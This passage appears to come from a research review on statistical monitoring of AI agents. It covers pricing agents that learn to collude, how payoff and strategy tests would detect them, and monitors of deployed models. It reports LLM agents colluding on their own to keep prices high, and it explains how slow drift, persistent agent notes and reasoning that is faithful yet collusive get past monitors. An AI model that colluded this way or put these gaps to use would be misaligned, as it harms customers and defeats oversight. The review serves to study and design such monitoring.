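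Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five learning agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. The monitor raised an alarm when a summary of the agents' behaviour left a band around its past average. When the band was fixed after step 300, normal learning set off repeated false alarms. Recalculating the band from the latest 200 steps avoided most of them.

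The moving band, however, could miss slow changes. One agent began replacing its answers with a fixed phrase, eventually 75% of the time. The monitor caught the change when it was spread over 10 steps but largely missed it when it was spread over 800. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow deviations. Their 100 repeated runs used a simpler program in place of the language model, and their method has no anytime-valid guarantee.

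*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) reports a similar result for gradual drift in finance. Its simulated agents first shifted among permitted kinds of decision and only later made prohibited ones. A monitor that compared all decisions with their expected distribution gave a median warning of 65 steps, compared with 12 for one that counted only prohibited decisions. Each step contained 400 decisions, and both monitors raised false alarms in at most 5% of clean episodes. The drift was designed to start among permitted decisions, which favours the first monitor. The 5% figure does not limit the chance of a false alarm over a monitor's lifetime.

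The largest of the newer studies, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026), tests for errors in the operator's model across 925 monitoring tasks in 23 environments. Its monitors bet against a model that gives a range for each probability. In the paper's running example, the model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success, but wind raises the true rate for moves to the right to 95%. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure is valid for the whole range, and wealth would reach 20 times its starting value after about 67 moves to the right. Monitors that pooled evidence across similar situations detected errors sooner than earlier designs and missed fewer. A marketplace operator could run such a test on its demand model alongside the payoff test.

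Real pricing agents may also miss much smaller gains than the 0.03 to 0.15 in the two-player simulations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) simulated a market in which switching to the best immediate response raised a learning seller's profit by at most about 1%, and usually by almost nothing. Since η is measured on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a 1% gain for a seller earning 0.5 would be η = 0.005. At a threshold of 80, the payoff test would need about 880 rounds if the seller missed exactly that amount every round and λ = 1, and about 350,000 in the worst case.

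## What experiments with pricing and trading agents show

The players in the simulated games followed strategies that the researchers wrote. In other experiments, AI agents chose their own prices or trades. None of these experiments included an anytime-valid monitor, but they show whether play settles, how random it is, whether agents react to past prices, and how many rounds a monitor would have.

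Most of the pricing experiments use the same market. Two sellers each pay a cost of 1 per unit. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells to a fraction

exp(4(2 − p₁)) / (exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

of potential customers. The equilibrium of the stage game is for both to charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. Each seller earns 0.223 per potential customer at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The formula also gives the profit from every price that a seller did not choose, so it is possible to work out when a payoff test would have raised an alarm.

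### Q-learning agents

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave both sellers Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous round. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate of the value of each price it could choose next. It chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less.

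The researchers considered play settled when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average, or about ten days at one round a second and 2,300 years at one a day. In the setup they studied most closely, average profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Both algorithms charged constant prices in 64% of the 1,000 sessions. In another 24%, prices alternated between two levels, and the remaining sessions had longer cycles.

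To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the deviating algorithm's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

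A payoff test would flag these algorithms anyway. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.322 per round, but either could earn about 0.353 in that round by charging 1.62 instead. With 15 prices per seller there are 30 processes, so the threshold at α = 5% is 600. At λ = 1, the wealth reaches 600 after about 210 rounds. Yet in half of the sessions each algorithm's final strategy was a best response to the other's, so they were in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the average session, an algorithm could have raised its long-run profit by only 0.2%.

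If monitoring starts in the first round, the alarm comes long before the sellers learn to keep prices high. An algorithm that chooses among the 15 prices at random also misses out on about 0.03 a round, so the payoff test flags it after roughly 200 rounds. The operator cannot tell from the time of the alarm whether the sellers have only started learning or have already learned to keep prices high.

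A strategy test is difficult for a different reason. The algorithms are almost deterministic once play has settled, but they respond to the previous round's prices. If the agreed strategy is "always charge 1.78", the monitor flags the forced price cut and then flags the rival for retaliating. To count the retaliation as compliance, the operator needs the algorithm's planned response to all 225 situations. The researchers could read these responses from the algorithm's table, which an operator who sees only prices doesn't have.

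The experiment also shows that reaching an equilibrium depends heavily on the game staying fixed. When one seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, fewer than 10% of sessions ended in a repeated-game equilibrium.

### Language-model agents and the wording of prompts

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of training in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each seller an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper was accepted for a 2026 conference, and its latest version reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

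Each round, each agent received a prompt with its cost, a price ceiling and the last 100 rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits. The model has no memory between calls, so the agent also wrote notes for its next round. The two agents could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

The experiment used two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. The "profit" prompt included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The "sales" prompt included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices than the sales prompt, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopoly's. Agents with the profit prompt also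 answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so the extra information in the sales prompt does not explain the difference.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the sales prompt, but prices were lower overall than in the original experiment. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% of runs with the sales prompt. A seller can therefore change its pattern of play by editing one sentence of a prompt, and a monitor that receives only price data cannot observe the edit directly.

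Both studies measured how prices depend on the previous round's prices. The figures below show how much lower an agent's price tends to be when one of the previous round's prices was 0.10 lower.

| Model and prompt | Own last price 0.10 lower | Rival's last price 0.10 lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4, sales | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit | 0.092 | 0.008 |
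| DeepSeek-V3.1, sales | 0.083 | 0.017 |

An agent's price responds only slightly to its rival's price and depends much more on its own last price. For GPT-4 with the sales prompt, the evidence of a response to the rival is weak. Fish and colleagues interpret the pattern as reward and punishment, but an agent that simply follows its rival's price would also produce it.

This persistence can cause false alarms in a strategy test that expects a fresh random draw every day. Suppose a seller with two prices uses each of them half the time but repeats yesterday's price on 74% of days. The correlation between one day's price and the next is then 0.48, similar to the correlation for GPT-4 with the profit prompt. If the operator tests for a fair coin by betting on repeats, the wealth reaches 20 after about 25 days, even though the seller's overall mix matches the agreement. The agreed strategy therefore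 has to specify how today's price may depend on yesterday's.

Agents' notes also influence their prices, but this influence can't be identified from the prices alone. Fish and colleagues reset completed runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the next price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Because notes carry over from one round to the next, they act like the persistent hidden states that can make a strategy test flag a compliant seller.

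### Which differences between agents break coordination

Real sellers are likely to differ in their models, data and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such differences with agents that ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They prompted patient agents to value each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, and short-sighted agents to consider only the current round. They ran each combination of agents ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

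| Sellers | Average rounds to settle | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 159 | 1.47 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 |
| One sees its rival's prices, the other does not | 151 | 1.58 |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 458 | 1.78 |
| Language model and trained Q-learner, no longer learning | did not settle | 1.51 |
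| Language model and Q-learner, still learning | did not settle | 1.58 |
| Three patient agents | 208 | 2.00 |
| Four patient agents | 542 | 1.63 |
| Five patient agents | did not settle | 1.51 |

For the combinations that did not settle, the price is the average across runs of the lowest price in round 1,000.

Differences between agents in patience and data brought prices closer to the competitive level without making play less stable. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. In a sample run, the larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one learned to follow. When a Q-learning algorithm played against a language model, the algorithm kept changing its price, and the language model repeatedly lowered its own in response.

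With four and five sellers, prices stayed further above the competitive level than Keppo and colleagues report. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and so find that five sellers ended only 3% above the competitive level. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five, which puts the observed prices about 23% and 15% above it. So although the five agents failed to settle, they did not compete prices down to the competitive level.

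The effect of these differences also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, two patient agents charged an average price of 2.31 over five runs. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the average to 2.00, and hiding its rival's prices from one agent lowered it to 2.09. Both averages are still above the monopoly price. Telling two patient agents to avoid collusion lowered the average to 1.04, barely above cost.

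These experiments provide too little evidence to justify a monitor that assumes stationary play. Keppo and colleagues counted prices as settled when they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. Two sellers that raised their prices together for 100 rounds would meet this condition. In a sample run with two patient agents, prices were almost constant, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.005. But each run ended as soon as it met the condition, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would have kept those prices for another 1,000 rounds.

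### Stable prices that fail the payoff test

Agents' behavior can be stable yet far from an equilibrium of the stage game. The next table shows how long a payoff test would take if both sellers kept charging the same price. It again uses λ = 1 and a threshold of 600, and assumes that each seller's 15 alternatives include the most profitable one.

| Price | Where agents averaged this price | Profit missed per round | Rounds to an alarm |
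|---|---|---|---|
| 2.31 | GPT-5-mini, both patient | 0.270 | 27 |
| 1.92 | (monopoly price) | 0.074 | 89 |
| 1.80 | DeepSeek reasoning model, both patient | 0.037 | 176 |
| 1.73 | DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.022 | 290 |
| 1.62 | DeepSeek reasoning model, one patient and one short-sighted | 0.007 | 910 |
| 1.47 | DeepSeek reasoning model, both short-sighted | 0 | no tendency to alarm |
| 1.40 | DeepSeek-V3.1, sales prompt | 0.002 | 3,600 |
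| 1.05 | GPT-5-mini, both short-sighted | 0.056 | 117 |

If the sellers charge different prices, the test can raise an alarm sooner. In a sample run of the patient and short-sighted pair, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted agent about 1.60. The patient agent could have earned about 0.015 more a round, and the test would flag it after about 430 rounds instead of 910.

The payoff test is fast enough for the highest prices. It would need almost all of a 300-round run for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the profit prompt, and more rounds than the experiment contained for several other combinations. If prices are set daily, 176 rounds take about six months and 910 take two and a half years.

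The test also flags prices that are too low. Two GPT-5-mini agents charging 1.05 trigger an alarm sooner than two agents charging 1.80, although customers benefit from the low prices. An operator looking for collusion should check which alternative price produced the alarm. If it is lower than the price charged, the sellers were charging more than their short-run interest justified.

Agents can charge very high prices without colluding successfully. Two sellers who both charge 2.31 lose so many customers that each earns only about 7% more than at the competitive price, compared with 47% more at 1.80.

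An operator therefore has to decide whether to monitor stability or equilibrium. Two agents that hold their prices at 1.80 would pass any test for a change in play but fail the payoff test within 176 rounds. The language model and the Q-learning algorithm that no longer learned would fail a stability test because their prices kept changing, even though those prices stayed near the competitive level.

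### Why the agents' stated reasoning is not enough

Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so a regulator might try to detect collusion by reading it. Lee and Park (2026) tested this idea in *Faithful yet Collusive*, using nine models in runs of 300 rounds. They measured collusion on the same scale as the Q-learning study, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

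To check the agents' reasoning, they listed the causes and effects that each agent described, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". They then used the price and sales records to find which variables helped to predict others. A score near 1 means the description matched the record.

| Model | Collusion score, two sellers | Collusion score, three sellers | Match between reasoning and record, two sellers |
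|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and the accuracy of the models' reasoning. A regulator who looked for misleading explanations would rate GPT-5 best, although it kept prices above the competitive level. The regulator would be as suspicious of Llama, which priced so low that it earned far less than the competitive profit, as of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

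Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot work as the only safeguard. It can still be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, openly described cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, so a regulator who read its reasoning could have noticed. The scores are uncertain. With three sellers and one of the two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69 over three runs.

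Tests on prices and profits do not depend on whether agents explain themselves honestly, but they may depend on how agents react to each other, which varied by model. With three GPT-5 agents, each agent's past prices helped to predict both rivals' prices in five of six runs. In a sample run with three Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, only one of the six possible predictive links between agents appeared, even though all three mentioned their rivals. A baseline that assumes independent sellers could therefore be badly wrong for one model even if it is nearly right for another.

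### Interventions that change the game

Garra also tried three ways to lower prices, with seven runs for each prompt. With the profit prompt and no intervention, the average price was 1.73. A warning that the market was being monitored lowered it to 1.58. A penalty on prices above the competitive level lowered it to 1.51. Adding a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47 lowered it to 1.33.

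The penalty and the new seller also change what a payoff test has to measure. In the penalty experiment, each seller built up a record of past overcharging, and the regulator deducted a share of it from the seller's profit in each round. A payoff table without these deductions overstates the profit from high prices. A seller's current price also affects its deductions in later rounds, and the payoff increment omits this effect even if the operator knows the penalty formula.

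The random seller is easier to handle because the operator sees its price every round and can include it when calculating what each alternative would have earned. With this seller in the market, the competitive price for the other two falls to about 1.38. Their average of 1.33 is therefore slightly too low for an equilibrium, and a payoff test would eventually flag them for charging too little.

### Trading agents

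There is much less evidence on trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found few studies that observe language-model agents trading together in a live market. None recorded coordination between agents from different firms. Most of the evidence on collusion and herding comes from simulated markets. In one simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages.

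In a competition called Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money over a short season. Such a competition does not provide the payoff table of a stage game, because a different order might have changed the market price or led other traders to respond, and the record does not show either effect.

An operator can run a strategy test without knowing the payoffs, but must know the probability of each action before the agent trades. For a language model, the operator could estimate these probabilities by running the agent many times on the same inputs. One study in the survey reran financial agents more than 4,700 times and found that leading models repeated their decisions 50–96% of the time. A monitor that treats a single rerun as the agreed decision will raise a false alarm after an average of 25 decisions if the agent has a 4% chance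 of deciding differently each time, and after an average of two if that chance is 50%.

The operator also needs the inputs themselves. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision, including the data the agent saw, the version of the model and any human intervention. Vendors update the models they host, so the version that trades may not be the one the firm tested, and the agent's probabilities can change without any decision by the firm.

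Short trials leave little time for evidence to accumulate. One live test in the survey followed nine models for 24 trading days. With one decision a day and a threshold of 20, a strategy test that bets on the right alternative needs about 23 days to detect a shift from 50% to 75%. It would usually miss a smaller shift in that time. Agents that trade every minute would make enough decisions within an hour, provided that they don't just repeat the previous decision.

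### When behaviour spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes TwinMarket, a simulated market with up to 1,000 investor agents, in which optimistic beliefs spread and grew into self-fulfilling bubbles. In another simulation, agents with similar prompts behaved alike. But the evidence is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents followed the herd less than people did.

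Such dependence does not by itself invalidate the false-alarm limit for a group of monitors. An operator who runs one process for each of 100 agents at α = 5% uses a threshold of 100/0.05 = 2,000. As in the payoff test, the limit comes from adding up the separate false-alarm probabilities, and this *union bound* holds even if the agents copy each other. If all 100 agents made identical choices, their monitors would raise any false alarms together, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be at most 1/2,000.

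The e-BH procedure also tolerates dependence, because expected values add up whether or not the agents are independent. It still requires a common reading time and shared information. If the agreed strategy allows agents to imitate each other, the operator has to include that imitation in the probabilities it tests.

Finding the agent that started the problem is harder. Suppose 100 sellers have each agreed to hold a sale on at most 2% of days. One seller starts holding sales on 10% of days, and its rivals respond with sales on 40%. With the best bet against each seller, the wealth in a rival's process reaches 2,000 about nine days after the rival changes, while the first seller's takes about 90 days. The rivals would see the first seller's next sale after ten days on average, so the monitor would usually flag the rivals long before the first seller. The alarms are all correct, because all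 of the sellers have broken the agreement, but their order wrongly suggests that a rival broke it first.

Agents can also change together without influencing each other, for example when a vendor updates the model they share. To tell imitation from a common cause, someone has to intervene, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut and Fish and colleagues did when they replaced an agent's notes. A company that runs its own agents can repeat a round with one agent's action changed and see whether the others still change. A marketplace operator usually cannot do this with its sellers' agents.

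## What monitors of deployed AI systems show

Most applied evidence on anytime-valid monitoring comes from single AI systems, such as a medical risk model or an agent that answers questions on its own. Five monitors show how differently researchers have defined the null hypothesis for such a system:

- Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, test whether an agent's final answer will be correct.
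- Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test whether the relationship between a model's inputs and the true outcomes is unchanged, while allowing the mix of inputs to shift.
- Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities match reality as well, or as badly, as they did before.
- Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, test whether a model's rate of large errors has stayed within a tolerance of its past rate.
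- Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a language model's behaviour has stayed within a tolerance of an earlier version's.

None of the five ran on a system in live use.

| Monitor | Data | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | Recorded agent runs on multi-step questions | 48%, with a limit of 50% | 81% of runs with wrong answers |
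| WATCH | Three recorded datasets with artificial shifts | None on unshifted images; limit of 1% in the delay tests | 116 to 190 observations |
| PITMonitor | 10,000 simulated streams per type of change | 3.8%, with a limit of 5% | 77, 189 or 1,919 observations, depending on the change |
| Harmful shift without labels | US census records, 2014–2018 | 1.9% of alarms | 48% of harmful shifts, about 430 observations after the shift |
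| Language-model audit | Text generated by three models for the test | Under 4%, with a limit of 5% | Almost 80% within 2,000 samples for the smallest changes |

The 1.9% for census records is the share of alarms that were false, not the probability of a false alarm, so it is not comparable with the other rates. The monitors also handle an uncertain baseline differently, which affects what their guarantees cover.

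### Estimating the baseline from past runs

E-valuator monitors an agent as it works through a task in steps. After each step, a second model, the verifier, scores the work so far. The monitor's wealth is the probability of those scores among failed runs divided by their probability among successful runs. This is the likelihood ratio from the strategy test, with successful runs in place of the agreed strategy.

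Neither probability is known, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier on past runs to estimate the chance of success from the scores. If that estimate is f and a share π of all runs succeed, the wealth is

(1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π).

For example, if 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the wealth is 4 × 4 = 16.

Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio, but an estimated ratio can grow too fast even when the agent is doing well. This happened with recorded online chess games, where the null hypothesis was that White would win and a chess engine supplied the scores. Games often lasted more than 50 moves, and at strict limits the errors in the estimated ratio pushed the false-alarm rate above α.

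To correct for this, Sadhuka and colleagues set the alarm threshold using a separate batch of successful past runs. They record the highest wealth each run reached and use these peaks to choose a threshold that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of past runs, keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α. If α and δ are both 5%, this takes at least 59 successful runs, because the highest of n peaks falls below the 95th percentile of all such peaks with probability 0.95ⁿ.

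The calibrated threshold can also detect more failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, runs averaged only 4.7 steps. With the false-alarm limit set at 50%, the usual threshold of 1/α caught 62% of failures with 21% false alarms, while the calibrated threshold caught 81% with 48%. That limit is far looser than most operators would choose, but the results show how much of the permitted error the usual threshold leaves unused on short runs. On a set of maths problems, stopping the flagged runs saved 19% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 58% to 50%.

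The calibrated guarantee holds only if future runs resemble past ones. A new verifier, a new version of the agent or a different mix of questions can invalidate it. The false-alarm limit also applies to each run separately, so false alarms add up over many runs. A marketplace operator who wants a lifetime limit for a pair of sellers needs a much stronger guarantee.

### Adapting to harmless change

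A baseline can also shift without harm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions may be as good as before.

WATCH ranks each new prediction error among past errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler cannot expect to profit by betting on the ranks. One observation can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1.5, so an alarm at a 1% false-alarm limit takes at least 12 observations.

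A second test uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH starts reweighting past records to resemble the new population. One experiment used a survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 records. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but a standard version of the test raised an alarm. WATCH adapted to the shift and did not raise one.

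WATCH estimates the weights with another classifier, and its false-alarm limit assumes that those weights are correct. An alarm can therefore mean either that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the weights are wrong. With the limit set at 1%, WATCH detected real changes in the relationship after 116 to 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks the model's errors directly.

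The original proof behind WATCH treated successive ranks as independent, but Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem requires that each new observation depend on which values came before but not on their order. The null hypothesis in their experiments meets this condition, so the results still hold, but a seller that copies its rival's latest price violates it because the seller's next price depends on the order of earlier prices.

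PITMonitor needs no baseline period, because it compares each observation with all earlier ones. For each forecast, it records the probability the model gave to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If these numbers tend to be near 1, the model's forecasts are too low. The null hypothesis is that the numbers keep the same distribution, whatever it is. A model that is always miscalibrated in the same way therefore passes, and one that improves can set off an alarm. Two sellers that colluded from the start and never changed their behavior would also pass.

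PITMonitor uses weighted bets that open in different rounds, as the lifetime monitors for late drift do. In Farran's simulations, the change came after 2,500 observations, and a bet opened then had to grow by a factor of about 125 million to raise an alarm on its own. PITMonitor still detected the change in every stream that had no earlier false alarm. It took 77 observations on average for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread in stages.

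ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, needed only 27, 27 and 115 observations on the same streams, and its false-alarm rate over the first 2,500 observations was 0.9%. But ADWIN has no limit on false alarms over an unlimited period. Farran also warns that PITMonitor's signal fades as data from after the change accumulate, so it may never detect a small change that follows a long stable period.

### Testing only for harm above a tolerance

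Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan consider models whose errors become known too late to be useful. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Their null hypothesis is that the rate of large errors, averaged since monitoring began, is no higher than the past rate plus a tolerance. This has the same form as the average null for games.

Since the errors are not yet visible, a second model predicts which cases will have large errors. The monitor counts the flagged cases and subtracts the share that the second model flagged wrongly in past data. The false-alarm limit depends on the assumption that this share does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but an operator cannot check it without the true outcomes.

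Estimating the baseline also limits what the monitor can detect. The test adds one margin for uncertainty in the past rate of large errors and another for uncertainty in the past rate of wrong flags. With 1,000 past records and a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each margin, the standard formula makes each about 4.3 percentage points. Together they total about 8.6 points and do not shrink as monitoring continues, so even with zero tolerance the monitor will usually miss an increase smaller than that. With 10,000 past records, the total falls to about 2.7 points.

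The researchers trained models on census data to predict income in one US state in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, while a simpler version that averaged the predicted errors caught 1%. On four other datasets with artificial shifts, the monitor caught 83%, but 11% of its alarms were false.

Richter and colleagues avoid estimating the baseline by keeping the original language model and running it again. They give the original and current models the same prompts and score each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier rounds, turns the two scores b and b′ into a bet that multiplies the wealth by

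(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The distance between the two models' behaviour is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network φ could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator of the bet is at most 1 + ε on average. Since 1 + ε never exceeds e^ε, the bet is valid.

To choose the tolerance ε, they made a change they considered harmless, to the settings that control a model's randomness, and measured a distance of 0.0038. Even a tolerance that small lowers log-wealth by 0.0038 per sample, or 3.8 over 1,000 samples, which is more than the log-wealth of 3.0 needed for an alarm at a wealth of 20.

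With the tolerance set to zero, the audit detected models whose safety training the researchers had removed, usually within hundreds of samples. In a translation test with a tolerance of about 0.007, it almost always distinguished a stronger model from the original after 100 samples. Richter and colleagues note that the audit is not designed to find backdoors, which change behaviour only in response to rare inputs.

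If an operator can neither estimate the baseline well nor rerun it, they can include the uncertainty in the null hypothesis. Kurečka and colleagues do this by allowing a range for each probability.

### Live testing with a control group

Software companies already use anytime-valid tests on live systems. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes their use in canary tests, in which a company first releases a software update to a small random group of devices. The test compares these devices with a control group that still runs the old version, and the company cancels the release if performance gets worse. Engineers want to stop a bad update immediately, so they check the data continuously.

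One canary test can track hundreds of measures, such as how long the app takes to load and how often a video stops to rebuffer. Many of these measures move together, so Lindon recommends e-BH, which allows for such dependence. He describes the practice but gives no false-alarm rates or detection delays.

The control group removes the need for a historical baseline, because if the network slows down in the evening, it slows down for both groups. A marketplace could not copy this design by giving a new pricing agent to half of the sellers in one market, because the other sellers would react to the new prices. It could randomise whole markets that do not affect each other, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

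*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that a monitor of this type raised no alarm in 48 live control runs of experimental agents in a research setting.

### When the evidence stays below the threshold

Not every visible difference leads to an alarm. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared four ways of running a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. It replayed recorded outputs from Qwen2.5, an open model, and counted an answer only if it was correct and arrived before the deadline. For each pair of methods, the null hypothesis was that neither had an advantage.

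The leading method varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the threshold of 20. The largest e-value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two methods had different results on only three of 120 prompts. The e-value can at most double with each such prompt, so three prompts could raise it only to 8. Reaching 20 would take at least five prompts that all favoured the same method. Allowing for all 72 comparisons in Gao's full grid raises the threshold to 1,440, which would take at least 11 such prompts.

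The result reflects a lack of evidence and does not show that the methods perform equally well. Market monitors have the same problem when few rounds are informative. In the payoff test, for example, the wealth for "low" does not change on days when the seller already prices low.

### What carries over to several agents

The betting method, the thresholds and the procedures for tracking many measures at once carry over to interacting agents. The ways of handling the baseline are harder to transfer, because they were developed for single systems, which have no rival whose changes could shift the baseline.

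Suppose an operator applies WATCH to a seller, with the rival's price as the input and the seller's own price as the outcome. If the rival raises its prices and the seller responds as it always has, the relationship between the two prices stays the same. WATCH is designed to adapt to such a shift without raising an alarm, which seems fair to the seller. But if both sellers follow the rule "match the rival's price" and drift upward together, the relationship also stays the same, and customers pay more. Each seller's price is the other's input, unlike in a hospital, where the model's predictions do not determine the next patient's age.

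Labels are also harder to obtain for sellers. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, and someone can check whether an agent's answer was correct. A seller's error is the profit it missed by not choosing another price, and no later event reveals that profit. An operator using the method of Amoukou and colleagues would have no labelled errors to train the second model on unless the sellers sometimes tried other prices.

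The language-model audit transfers more easily. A company could keep the approved version of its pricing agent, run it on the same market records as the current version and compare their prices. This would detect a change in the agent without requiring payoffs or a written strategy. It would not show whether the agents were still in equilibrium, because the records don't show how rivals would have responded to the approved version's prices.

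An operator also cannot detect all collusion in a market by running one such monitor per agent. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidding agents that collude only through the dependence between their bids, so a test of one agent's bids alone cannot detect the collusion. The operator needs joint data on the agents, as with the sellers who ignored their intermediary.

### The state of live market monitoring

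No research paper published in 2026 appears to describe an operator using an anytime-valid test to monitor a live pricing, trading or marketplace system for equilibrium. A company could be using such a test without publishing it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that outside parties, or the agents themselves, could use their tests, but evaluated the tests only in simulated games.

Automated agents operate in live markets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions retail systems that reprice products many times a day in response to competitors, and Tesla's Autobidder, which trades electricity from a large battery in South Australia. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. That study analysed the market afterwards,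 whereas a monitor would have to raise the alarm while prices were rising.

Systems of connected language-model agents are less common. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately built systems in which agents coordinate, so there are few live systems on which to try an equilibrium monitor. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseer agents that would screen prices, bids and allocations for suspiciously stable patterns.

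### What marketplaces would need to monitor and share

Reid and colleagues wrote their framework at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government and published it in August 2026. It offers organisations a range of safeguards to choose from and does not impose requirements. For a marketplace that hosts agents from several companies, it suggests monitoring the whole population of agents for:

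- price changes that happen at the same time
- sequences of bids that reinforce each other
- matching changes in supply or demand among participants who are supposed to be independent
- large numbers of buying agents switching between sellers or marketplaces at once.

These signals could trigger a circuit breaker, which would automatically pause or slow trading. Since no participant can see the whole pattern, Reid and colleagues recommend requiring companies to share their monitoring data as a condition of joining the marketplace. Companies would log their agents' messages, reasoning and actions, and report incidents to the other participants. Each company would sign the record of what its agents did, and a shared log would make later tampering visible. A shared identity system would link every agent to a responsible organisation. Companies would also test their agents together before and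 during deployment.

This would give the operator a joint record of play, but the signals alone do not define a null hypothesis. Two sellers may raise prices on the same day because their costs rose. To prove a limit on false alarms, the operator has to specify how closely compliant sellers' prices may move together.

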